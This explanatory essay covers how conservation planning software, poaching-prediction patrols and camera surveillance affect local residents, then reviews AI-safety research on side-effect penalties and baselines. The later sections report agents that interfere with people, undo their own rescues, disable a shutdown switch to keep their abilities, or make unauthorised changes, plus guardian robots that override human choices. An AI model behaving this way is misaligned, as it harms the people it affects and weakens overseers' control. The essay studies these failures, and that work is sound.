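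Fleury and colleagues tested an alternative for 773 threatened marine species, using ocean squares 50 km across. They estimated the harm to each species from fishing, accidental catch, shipping and habitat damage by multiplying the intensity of each threat by the species' vulnerability to it. They then compared three plans, each of which met its targets with the least loss of fishing.

| What the plan had to achieve | Squares | Fishing value given up | Reduction in human impact |
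|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 30% of each species' range | 43,826 | $10.9 billion | 17.3% |
| Cut impact on each species by 17.3% | 17,660 | $6.5 billion | 19.6% |
| Both | 44,115 | $11.7 billion | 21.0% |

The second plan reduced harm more than the first with 60% less area, but it did so by covering places where people fish. Its average square held about $370,000 of fishing value, compared with about $250,000 in the first plan. Fleury and colleagues call the second plan probably unrealistic because of the conflict and hardship it could cause, and they prefer the third. Their figures don't account for boats moving elsewhere, which would make every plan less effective.

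Their cost measure counts the commercial value of the catch, so a village with a small catch adds little to the cost of a square 50 km across, even if the village lives on that catch.

### Which coding choices lead where

How planning software credits protection largely determines whether it selects land where people are, and how it measures cost determines which people are affected. If a species counts as protected anywhere inside the boundary, empty land gets as much credit as inhabited land, so any cost attached to people makes the software avoid the places they use. If only a reduction in damage counts, empty land gets no credit, and the software must select places where people are active, starting with the people whose displacement has the lowest cost.

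CAPTAIN's reward includes a carbon term and a biodiversity term. The carbon term counts only changes in carbon, so restoring an untouched forest adds almost nothing to the reward. The biodiversity term counts any population inside a chosen cell, even if the cell was never disturbed.

| Coding choice | Likely effect on where the plan goes |
|---|---|
| Credit for species inside the boundary | Away from people |
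| Credit for reducing disturbance | Towards people |
| Cost rises with disturbance, as in CAPTAIN's simulations | Away from heavily used land |
| Cost follows market value | Away from the rich and towards the poor |
| The plan must cover a fixed area | Into inhabited land once suitable empty land runs out |
| Inhabited land removed from the map | Away from people, if the map is accurate |

These effects can cancel out or reinforce each other, so readers can't tell much from a tool's label about whom its plans would displace. The combination of the second and fourth choices is the most dangerous for poor residents.

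A plan that avoids expensive land can still include land where people live. Hunters and herders often live in remote places with low market values, and a reserve there may be on land that only farmers and loggers would consider leftover.

### Taking Indigenous land off the map

Eckert, Brown and colleagues (2023) used a hard constraint of this kind in *30×30 biodiversity gains rely on national coordination*, which used the planning program Zonation to work out how Canada could best protect 30% of its land. Zonation accepts a mask, a layer that marks which land it can select. Eckert and colleagues used the mask to exclude Indigenous land, about 6% of the country, and land that people had heavily altered, another 5.7%. They reasoned that the government has no authority to create protected areas on Indigenous land, and that Indigenous land already holds about as much biodiversity as protected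 areas do.

Masking a square protects the people there much more firmly than assigning it a cost, because the software can't select a masked square however much rare wildlife it contains. But the mask protects only people whose land appears on it. Eckert and colleagues took its boundaries from a government database and describe the excluded areas as ceded land. They also note that most of Canada is unceded Indigenous land. That land stayed available for selection, so the mask left out many people whose claims the state hasn't settled, who are among those most likely to need its protection.

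Masking out heavily altered land has a similar effect. It excludes cities and intensive farms because they are poor candidates for protection, but leaves the people who have changed the land least inside the area under consideration.

Masking can increase the pressure on other land. If the program leaves out the wildlife on Indigenous land, a species that is doing well there may appear to need protection elsewhere. It would be better to record such land as already conserved, if its owners agree, and still prevent the program from selecting it.

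Eckert and colleagues write that new protected areas should advance Indigenous rights and title, and they point to earlier work on designing them with Indigenous consent and leadership. They didn't intend their plan to settle who governs the land, and they acknowledge that their calculations leave out equitable governance.

### The critique of global priority maps

The same problems are harder to notice on a map of the whole world. *Prospects and perils in the geospatial turn of conservation* (Sze and Sauls, 2025) argues that global maps look objective but contain many hidden choices. Some exclude all farmland when estimating where species can live, even if it is farmed gently. Others count any human influence as negative. Satellite images can show that a place is grassland without showing that herders use it, so a map may label their pasture as degraded land to be restored. Many maps also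 measure cost in market prices, which are a poor measure for land that several groups use and value in different ways.

Better data would fix only some of this. Sze and Sauls note that Indigenous knowledge is often hard to represent on maps, and that mapmakers sometimes leave it out deliberately to protect sacred sites. A blank area on a map may be unused, unsurveyed, or used by people who have good reasons not to disclose it.

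Sze and Sauls are conservationists and don't want to abandon global maps. They ask researchers to state their assumptions in the main text of a paper, consider how different methods would change the result, and work with the communities the result might affect. These steps are sensible, but they wouldn't stop a government from using a well-documented map badly.

Their article argues the point without measuring it, but there is some evidence that the concern is justified. In 2020 Strassburg and colleagues published a widely publicised map of where restoring farmland would bring the most biodiversity and carbon for the least money. Schultz, Brockington and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps*, examined the places it ranked in the top 15%. The map gave higher priority to countries that were poorer, more unequal and less food secure, and where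 more people worked in farming. They found a similar pattern within tropical countries. We would expect this from the two-cell example, but poor tropical countries also have a lot of biodiversity, so low prices probably don't explain all of it.

Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people*, concluded that policymakers should not use the map in its current form because it risked displacing marginalised people and undermining food security and democracy. The mapmakers replied that they hadn't meant it "to guide local implementation" directly, according to Mongabay's *Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration* (2022). That is a fair answer to the charge that they were recommending evictions, but it is less convincing as a safeguard, since a global ranking can influence which countries receive restoration money long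 before anyone draws up a local plan. Many people could be affected, as at least 12% of the population of low-income countries live on land with potential for forest restoration, according to *Fifteen essential science advances needed for effective restoration*.

*Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) points out that powerful people had a large say in how environmental problems were defined long before AI. Reinforcement learning passes some of that power to whoever defines the agent's options and rewards, even if an elected government makes the final decision. The agent's advice is also harder to question, because a neural network's ranking comes without reasons. If a fishery collapses after a government follows that advice, or one group gains at another's expense, it may be unclear who is responsible.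 At the time, most of these uses were still proposals, so there was little evidence of harm from actual decisions.

Maps can also include people from the start. *Combining socioeconomic and biophysical data to identify people-centric restoration opportunities* added living standards and land tenure to restoration data for 579 districts in India, and found 116 in the poorer half that had high potential for restoration. Most land in most districts was private, which the paper gives as a reason to favour restoring farms and pasture over planting forests for carbon. On a map that recorded only wildlife, carbon and price, many of the 116 districts might have looked like good places to buy land.

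## AI patrols and surveillance in protected areas

Rangers in protected areas have to decide where to patrol. Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia covers 4,300 square kilometres and had 72 rangers in 2018, so most of it went unwatched on any given day. Researchers have built software that predicts where poachers will poach and plans patrols accordingly. Many parks have also added cameras and drones, which record ordinary visitors too.

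### How PAWS plans a patrol

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. PAWS divides a park into one-kilometre squares and time into periods of about three months. For each square, it has data on terrain, wildlife and the distance to features such as rivers, roads and villages. It uses patrol records to label a square 1 for any period in which rangers found a snare, a cartridge or another sign of poaching there, and 0 otherwise.

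A 1 is reliable, but a 0 may only mean that rangers didn't search thoroughly enough. PAWS therefore trains several models and combines their predictions. Each model ignores the 0s from squares that rangers patrolled less than a certain amount. In the main version, the models are Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

The second stage plans the routes using a "green security game", a mathematical model of a contest between rangers, who can't be everywhere, and poachers, who respond to where the rangers go. Every route starts and ends at a patrol post, and the plan earns one point for each attack that rangers detect. The planner can also mark down uncertain squares, so that each is worth

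g × (1 − βν)

where g is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, ν is the uncertainty and β sets how cautious the plan should be, all between 0 and 1. With β at 1, a little-known square with a 40% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth 0.20. A familiar square with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.27, so the planner prefers it.

### The field tests

To test the predictions, Xu and colleagues chose rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as high, medium or low risk. They asked rangers to patrol these areas without telling them the ratings.

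| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls, Uganda, 2017–18: squares with signs of poaching | Distance patrolled per square | Srepok, Cambodia, 2018–19: squares with signs of poaching | Distance patrolled per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 5.0 km | 14 of 42 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2.1 km | 5 of 40 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2.5 km | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2.3 km |

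At Murchison Falls, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk square, so they may have found more there partly because they searched more. In Srepok, the effort was similar everywhere, which makes that result more convincing. A second trial there showed the same pattern.

Srepok's rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. This is weaker evidence, because the park had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016. The tests also checked only the predictions, and didn't compare the software's routes with routes that rangers would have chosen. Xu and colleagues used the model, not a count of snares, to calculate the 30% average gain in snare detection that they report for cautious planning.

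Rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares, so the larger benefit of patrols should be deterrence. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in seven years of records from two Ugandan parks, accounting for how hard rangers were searching at the time. A typical increase in past patrolling (one standard deviation) lowered the odds of finding poaching in a square by between 4% and 26%, depending on the park and the period. But finds in neighbouring squares raised the odds, which suggests that some poachers moved to nearby squares, although a wave of poaching across the whole area could produce the same pattern. It remained unclear how much patrols reduced poaching across a whole park.

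### Where patrol software stands in 2026

PAWS reached parks through SMART, a program that rangers use to record patrols. WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* announced that version 7 would include a trial form of predictive patrol planning, and SMART describes a field test of PAWS in a Belizean reserve. In later research, *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to model more complicated poacher behaviour. Its tests used synthetic and real poaching data.

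Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that 1,200 sites in more than 100 countries use SMART, and that more than 900 sites use EarthRanger, which shows rangers and tagged animals on a live map. The two are merging into one product, SERCA, and the developers expected to start releasing it before the end of 2026. *Kenya turns to smart tech for wildlife conservation* (Nakola, 2026) reports that Kenya's wildlife service is also adding AI surveillance and drones to its operations.

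These figures don't show how many parks act on AI predictions. Rony García, who runs biological research for the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala, told Mongabay that everyone had collected a lot of data but "very few people are really analyzing what is happening there". Many parks probably still use the software mainly to record what rangers saw.

### What the patrol data leave out

PAWS's labels record whether rangers found signs of poaching, but not who was responsible or why. People hunt in the two Ugandan parks for ivory to sell and bushmeat to eat, and a snare set for either purpose gets the same label, 1. Rangers rarely meet the person who set it. Of 2,063 poaching observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers, and 54 of those led to an arrest or a fine.

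Gathering firewood isn't labeled as poaching, so PAWS does not directly send rangers after people who collect it. But the planner's score leaves out lawful visitors. Suppose two squares have the same predicted chance of a snare, but 40 women cross one of them every day to gather wood legally. The planner scores both squares the same, even though patrolling the one the women cross means stopping or frightening people who have done nothing wrong. A park could subtract a penalty for each innocent person its rangers stop, but it would first have to record those stops.

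### How past finds direct new patrols

Patrol records can also misrepresent where offences happen. Suppose rangers find a snare on one patrol in ten in each of two valleys. Past patrols mostly covered the northern valley, so the records show 30 finds there and 10 in the south. If planning software allocates patrols in proportion to past finds, it sends 300 of the next 400 patrols north. Those patrols find 30 more snares, and the 100 southern patrols find 10. The totals are now 60 and 20, which seem to confirm that snares are more common in the north, even though patrols find them at the same rate in both valleys.

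Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this problem for city police in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Drawing a ball sends an officer to that neighbourhood, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with the higher rate.

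Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the police already are, but they don't remove it. Parks on bad terms with their neighbours may receive fewer such reports. Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the data can fix the problem. In the two-valley example, dividing the number of finds by the number of patrols would give a rate of 10% in both valleys.

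PAWS is less exposed than the urn model because it allows for patrol effort and uses terrain to predict risk in places that rangers seldom visit. But its caution setting pulls the other way, since the most uncertain squares tend to be the ones with the fewest patrols. Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, designed an alternative that deliberately explores. In its basic form, it adds a bonus to each square's estimated value:

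√(3 ln t / 2n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often rangers have tried a given level of effort there. After 100 rounds the bonus is 1.18 for a square with 5 visits and 0.37 for one with 50, which pushes patrols towards neglected places. The method did better than earlier ones on poaching data from Cambodia.

Exploration should give a more accurate map of offences, but the reward is still the number of places where rangers detect them. The evidence for the loop is a proof and simulations based on cities. It gives good reason to expect the same loop in a park that relies on raw counts of finds, but doesn't show how often this happens or how many residents it affects.

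### The Corbett Tiger Reserve study

The best evidence of how surveillance affects residents comes from Corbett, a tiger reserve in northern India. Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, did 14 months of fieldwork there between October 2018 and December 2019 and interviewed 270 people. Simlai and colleagues published the findings about women in *The Gendered Forest* (2024).

Women from nearby villages gather firewood, grass and herbs in the forest, and many also go there to escape violence or heavy drinking at home. According to the University of Cambridge, rangers flew drones over the women to frighten them out of the forest, although they had a legal right to gather these materials. According to an AFP report in Dawn, some women dropped their firewood and ran for cover. A wildlife camera photographed one woman going to the toilet, and the picture circulated in local Facebook and WhatsApp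 groups.

The cameras also changed how women behaved when nobody was harassing them. The women sing while they work, partly to keep tigers and elephants away. Near cameras they sang more quietly because they didn't know who might be listening, and this made dangerous surprise encounters with the animals more likely. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though nobody can know whether the cameras contributed.

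Long interviews can show that these things happened and how, but not how often drone harassment or extra animal attacks occurred. Corbett is also only one reserve, and the devices there didn't need AI to cause this harm. AI would make it easier to watch many people, because software can find the images that show people among thousands of images and send them to a ranger's phone.

Simlai told Mongabay India that the press had sensationalised the findings by suggesting that the state had ordered cameras and drones to spy on people. Simlai wants laws on the technology's use and the consent of the people it records, but doesn't want it banned.

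### Misuse by officials and effects of the design

The drone flights and the sharing of the photograph were misuse, and would stop if every official followed sensible rules. Women might still sing quietly because of how the cameras are designed. A motion-triggered camera photographs whoever passes, and a woman walking by can't tell who will see the picture.

This effect isn't unique to Corbett. *The social implications of using drones for biodiversity conservation* warns that drones can cause fear and hostility simply because people don't know why the drones are there. In *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent*, villagers asked whether sound recorders would pick up their conversations and whether servicing a device could get them into trouble with forest guards.

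Some of the misuse at Corbett was also easy to foresee. Simlai says that the most junior forest staff across India can see camera images, that many of them are friendly with village men, and that no rules govern what they do with the pictures. A woman who complains may first have to explain why she was in the forest, particularly if officials regard her village as an encroachment. A few bad rangers are therefore only part of the explanation. Restricting access to the images or deleting pictures of people would have prevented some of the harm.

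### How enforcement might escalate and lock in funding

María Pérez-Ortiz argues in *Position* that AI enforcement can change a whole conservation system even when the software works as intended. Better detection may lead poachers to move, become more sophisticated or turn violent. Surveillance and force may make local people trust rangers less and so cooperate less. Arrests and seizures are easy to count, so they attract donors' money that might have gone to community projects. Attacks on rangers become a reason for more weapons and surveillance, which can provoke more attacks.

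If all of these happened together, a park could report better results every year while becoming harder to protect without force. Pérez-Ortiz proposes judging such systems on trust, violence and how hard it would be to change course, as well as on poaching.

The argument that AI patrols displace poachers, increase violence and take money from community projects is based on earlier research into militarised conservation rather than new measurements. The Ugandan patrol data support the claim that poachers move, but not the claims about violence or funding. A good test would compare parks before and after they adopted predictive patrols, including their spending on communities and attacks on rangers. The funding argument seems plausible because donors like numbers, but it is not yet an established effect of AI.

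### What rangers and wildlife gain

The case for patrol tools is strongest where the threat is severe. Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025) describes Kafue National Park in Zambia, where 49 patrol teams protect more than 200 lions, the country's largest cheetah population and 21 species of antelope from intense poaching. Managers use EarthRanger to follow vehicles, patrols and collared animals, and SMART to combine the teams' reports. In Srepok, where protection was insufficient, poachers wiped out the tigers, which were last seen in 2007.

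Removing a snare doesn't take anything from a woman collecting firewood. Accurate predictions of poaching could even help her, because rangers have less reason to patrol areas where they expect little of it. Whether she benefits depends on how managers use the time saved and whether she gathers wood where other people set snares.

### Who owns the cameras and the data

Another reply is that local organisations can run the technology themselves. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, which identifies animals in camera images on the field organisation's own computer. Fergus's group previously ran a service that sent every image, including pictures of people in Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, to servers in Britain.

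Images that cameras send by email pass through a mail company, even if the computer receiving them is on site. They stay on site only if the cameras upload directly to that computer and the alerts also avoid outside servers. In bench tests of this arrangement, alerts went out about six seconds after an upload finished. The recommended model named the right species in 90% of test images from three African countries. Fergus hasn't yet published field measurements. Local owners also have to pay for power, security and backups.

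Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use the system, including a community forest association in Nairobi. At another Kenyan site, an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community. This protective use of AI is part of an effort to reduce conflict between people and elephants, and it doesn't require anyone to leave.

Fergus concedes that the suspected poacher in an alert could equally be a resident collecting firewood. An organisation with local control of the system can turn off alerts for people, but doing so makes the system much less useful against poaching.

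It also matters which local people control the surveillance. Keeping every image on site would not have protected the women at Corbett, because the people misusing the equipment were local officials and village men. Control by residents is more promising. The Peruvian communities that received satellite alerts decided for themselves how to respond, and the Van Gujjars, herders whom the authorities have evicted from Indian forests, now use drones and GPS to map their land claims. In the acoustic monitoring study, villagers asked to run the recorders themselves. But a village committee made up only of men could still leave women with no say over who sees pictures of them.

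## How the choice of baseline makes an agent interfere with people

No designer can list everything that a score should include, so AI safety researchers have looked for a general penalty that discourages an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The penalty needs a baseline to measure change against. With the wrong baseline, the agent loses points when people change things, and it can raise its score by stopping them.

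### How a side-effect penalty works

A side effect is a change that the task didn't call for, such as a vase that a robot breaks while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score the agent at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much the penalty matters. An agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room walks around the vase, because the shortcut saves too little time to be worth it.

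The simplest choice of d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. It is the highest expected value of γ^N the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps to reach x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has an R of 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has an R of 0. With γ at 1, R is the probability of ever reaching x. The formula takes the larger of the difference and 0, so it counts only losses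 of reachability.

This makes the penalty itself a protective objective. It protects the set of states the agent can reach, and people constantly make some of those states unreachable.

### The sushi environment

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's moves, and a diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can reach it just as quickly without touching the dish.

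If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty when the diner eats the dish, because eating is irreversible and puts every state that contains the dish out of reach. The agent can avoid the penalty by stepping into the dish's square and knocking the dish off the belt.

In a three-state version, the dish is on the belt, on the counter or eaten. The agent can move it between the belt and the counter, and the diner eats it if the agent leaves it on the belt. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all three states while the dish is on the belt or the counter, but once the diner has eaten it, the agent can reach only the "eaten" state.

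| Baseline | Penalty if the diner eats | Penalty if the agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (dish on the belt) | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 | 0 |
| What would have happened without the agent (dish eaten) | 0 | 0 |

With β at 30, an agent using the first baseline loses 20 of its 50 points if it lets the diner eat and none if it takes the dish. The second baseline removes this incentive to take the dish, but it also gives the agent no reason to leave the dish alone, because R measures only what the agent can reach, not whether the diner gets lunch. A variant that counts gains in reachability as well as losses would give the agent a penalty of 0.67 for taking the dish.

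Krakovna and colleagues scaled the results in the full environment so that 1 was the best possible performance and 0 meant taking the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state lowered the score to 0, while measuring it from either of two baselines based on the agent doing nothing gave a score close to 1. The simpler measure, difficulty of getting back, didn't cause interference even from the starting state, but only because the agent could never return there whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour.

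### Why keeping options open leads to interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally define interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They remove the task reward, leaving only the side-effect term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can then score more than it would by following a default course of action, such as standing still.

The side-effect term in this paper is a bonus for being able to complete tasks that someone might set later. In the smallest example, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and it can't move back. Preventing the change keeps both states available, at the cost of reaching state 1 one step later. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere whenever

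F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that a future task will need state 0 or state 1. With γ at 0.99, the agent lets events take their course only if a future task is at least 100 times as likely to need state 1. Few designers would guess that an agent told to keep its options open needs odds like that before it leaves people alone.

One remedy gives an agent the full bonus if it can do future tasks as well as it could have after following the default all along. This provably removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In the sushi environment, the agent took the dish in every episode without this baseline and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent took the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

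The problem is harder when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a person who walks into a room might have a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere in the cases where the person would knock it over, but it should still avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it has to compare the effects of its actions with what would otherwise have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

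### Three baselines compared

| Baseline | Does the agent interfere with people? | Does it undo its own good work? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Yes, when people do something irreversible | No | Who caused a change |
| The world had the agent never acted | No, in the tests | Often | Whether the change was the purpose of the task |
| The world had the agent skipped only its last step | No, in the tests | No | Damage it could still prevent from its earlier actions |

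The second column of answers comes from a test with another conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. An agent using relative reachability with γ at 0.99 collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The agent didn't offset when γ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses, because it could have reversed the rescue at any time and so had no penalty to cancel.

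*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, stepwise inaction, to stop offsetting. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it is penalized for each change once. To catch delayed damage, it also has to forecast the results of both acting and doing nothing.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. By the next step, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues had previously favoured the stepwise baseline, but they therefore returned to the never-acted baseline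 in 2020. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving a car did nothing, the car would crash, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car would not count as a side effect.

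### Attainable utility preservation and later work

Turner and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. Attainable utility preservation tracks how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, where relative reachability tracks which states it could reach. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where i runs over the extra goals, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's task reward falls by this sum, divided by its total ability to achieve the extra goals and multiplied by a weight λ.

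As few as five random extra goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds, apparently because breaking things gets in the way of most goals. The main version, with the stepwise baseline, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. A version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, the same failure as in the sushi example but with a different formula.

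The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can keep its abilities by disabling the switch. That is a gain compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. But counting gains also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing other work. The penalty would discourage it from capturing the carbon dioxide.

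Later researchers extended the method without settling which baseline to use. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) took it beyond toy grid worlds and found that it could work with a single random goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) used stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, and penalised only harmful effects. Early experiments used a perfect simulator, which real agents don't have, to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proposes a way to learn which future events an action makes more or less likely, separately from what would happen anyway.

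Some research also considers losses like the diner's missed lunch. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measures how an agent's actions change what others can expect to achieve, as well as the agent's own options. One of its formulas compares other people's prospects with those in the starting state and counts only reductions. That is safe in the paper's basic setting because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. In a restaurant, where people act while the agent is working, the choice of baseline would matter again.

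A simplifying assumption can also reintroduce a baseline. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five objectives, with attainable utility preservation fourth and the task last. In the single-round version, doing nothing leaves the world as it was. This assumption is harmless in a one-round game, but when people keep acting, comparing the outcome with an unchanged world would count their actions during each step as the agent's impact.

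Whoever chooses the baseline can choose one that makes the agent look better. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the side effects of AI agents in which a contract specifies the "do nothing" baseline in advance, so that an operator can't choose it after seeing the charge.

### The wilderness baseline

The starting-state error also occurs in conservation. Park laws that ban all human presence use land without people as the baseline, as does CAPTAIN with its "natural state". The starting-state agent uses the state before the diner has acted. In both cases, an ordinary act such as gathering firewood or eating lunch counts as damage because it departs from the baseline.

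Turner and colleagues point out that the starting-state baseline assumes the world is already arranged well when the agent arrives. The agent would therefore have reason to keep things as it found them, including whatever people had built. In a forest village, it might stop a family from pulling down its own house. A wilderness standard counts the village's houses as damage, so it can justify moving the villagers out.

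The starting state also existed and can be recorded by a designer, whereas a wilderness may never have existed in the form planners imagine. At Fish Lake in California, for example, fires set by people probably helped keep the forest open for centuries. Choosing a wilderness standard is a judgement about what nature ought to be like. The starting-state baseline is mostly a technical mistake, because it counts changes made by everyone when its designers wanted to measure only the agent's impact.

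The inaction baselines resemble the matched comparisons used to study parks, since both estimate what would have happened without the intervention. If park authorities had to account for all their effects this way, evictions would count toward the park's impact, because the residents would otherwise have stayed.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) nearly reverse the wilderness standard in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their baseline is the world with no agent deployed, in which people carry on as usual. They measure a catastrophe by how far the agent moves the world from that baseline towards a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse. In their main examples, such a shift undoes the benefits of past human activity.

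### When a guardian has to interfere

An objection to this is that a guardian sometimes has to interfere. If a poacher is about to shoot a rhino, the rhino would die in a world without the agent, and a penalty that never counts human action as a side effect gives the agent no reason to save it.

Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from the default for some purpose other than the task. If the task is to stop poachers, stopping one isn't interference in their sense, and the reward for doing so can outweigh the penalty. The agent's reason to stop poachers is meant to come from that reward, not from the penalty. The baseline only removes an extra motive that the designer never intended.

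That answers the objection, but it also means the baseline offers little protection from an agent whose task is protective. Suppose a forest-guarding agent gets 10 points for stopping a poacher and 0.5 for stopping a woman with firewood, and each stop carries a penalty of 2. The agent stops the poacher and lets the woman pass. If the designer multiplies the rewards by five, stopping the woman is worth 2.5, more than the penalty, so the agent stops her too. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, just as a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty for residents' losses in planning software. The penalty also has to count her loss, and relative reachability might not, since a forest with more wood in it leaves the agent with at least as many options.

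Nayebi's ranking puts low impact above the task, so no number of saved trees can justify a larger impact. The agent also waits for a person's approval before acting. A guardian built this way would be much safer for the woman, but slow to act against the poacher if nobody was there to approve.

Offsetting is a particular danger for agents with protective tasks, such as rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. An agent that earned a single reward for saving a rhino, and measured its impact against the world where it never acted, would keep losing points for as long as the rhino lived. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, which makes the rescue a task that never ends. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that a reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large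 enough to outweigh the penalties for other side effects.

Another approach is to judge an action by whether the user authorised it, rather than by comparing its result with another state of the world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage, even if it was harmless. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The worst results came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two matched the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking 38.8% of the time.

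A permission list suits a guardian better than a baseline does, because permissions can apply to some people and not others. Permission to stop someone carrying a rifle doesn't cover stopping someone carrying firewood, even if doing so might save many trees. But in these tests the user gave the permission. A park manager could authorise closing a footpath, and the people who use it to walk to the well would have no say.

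## When people are the thing being protected

In the cases so far, people got in the way of something else that an agent was protecting. An agent whose job is to keep people safe can also disempower them. Its score falls when people are harmed, and many injuries and deaths result from things people chose to do, so it can raise its score by taking those choices away.

Suppose a guardian is scored on the chance that a woman survives the year. Her climbing carries a 0.1% risk of death, her cycling 0.02% and everything else 0.08%. Banning climbing halves her total risk. Cycling then accounts for a fifth of what remains, so the guardian bans that next. Some activity will always carry the most remaining risk, so the guardian's rules are never strict enough.

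### Two early stories about guardians

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer to work for nothing. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over from police officers and bank tellers, and then forbid anything that might endanger a person. People who resist get brain surgery that leaves them content. Whenever obeying people conflicts with guarding them, the humanoids choose guarding. Williamson later traced the story's mood to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where loving adults were so afraid of accidents that they kept him in a crib for too long.

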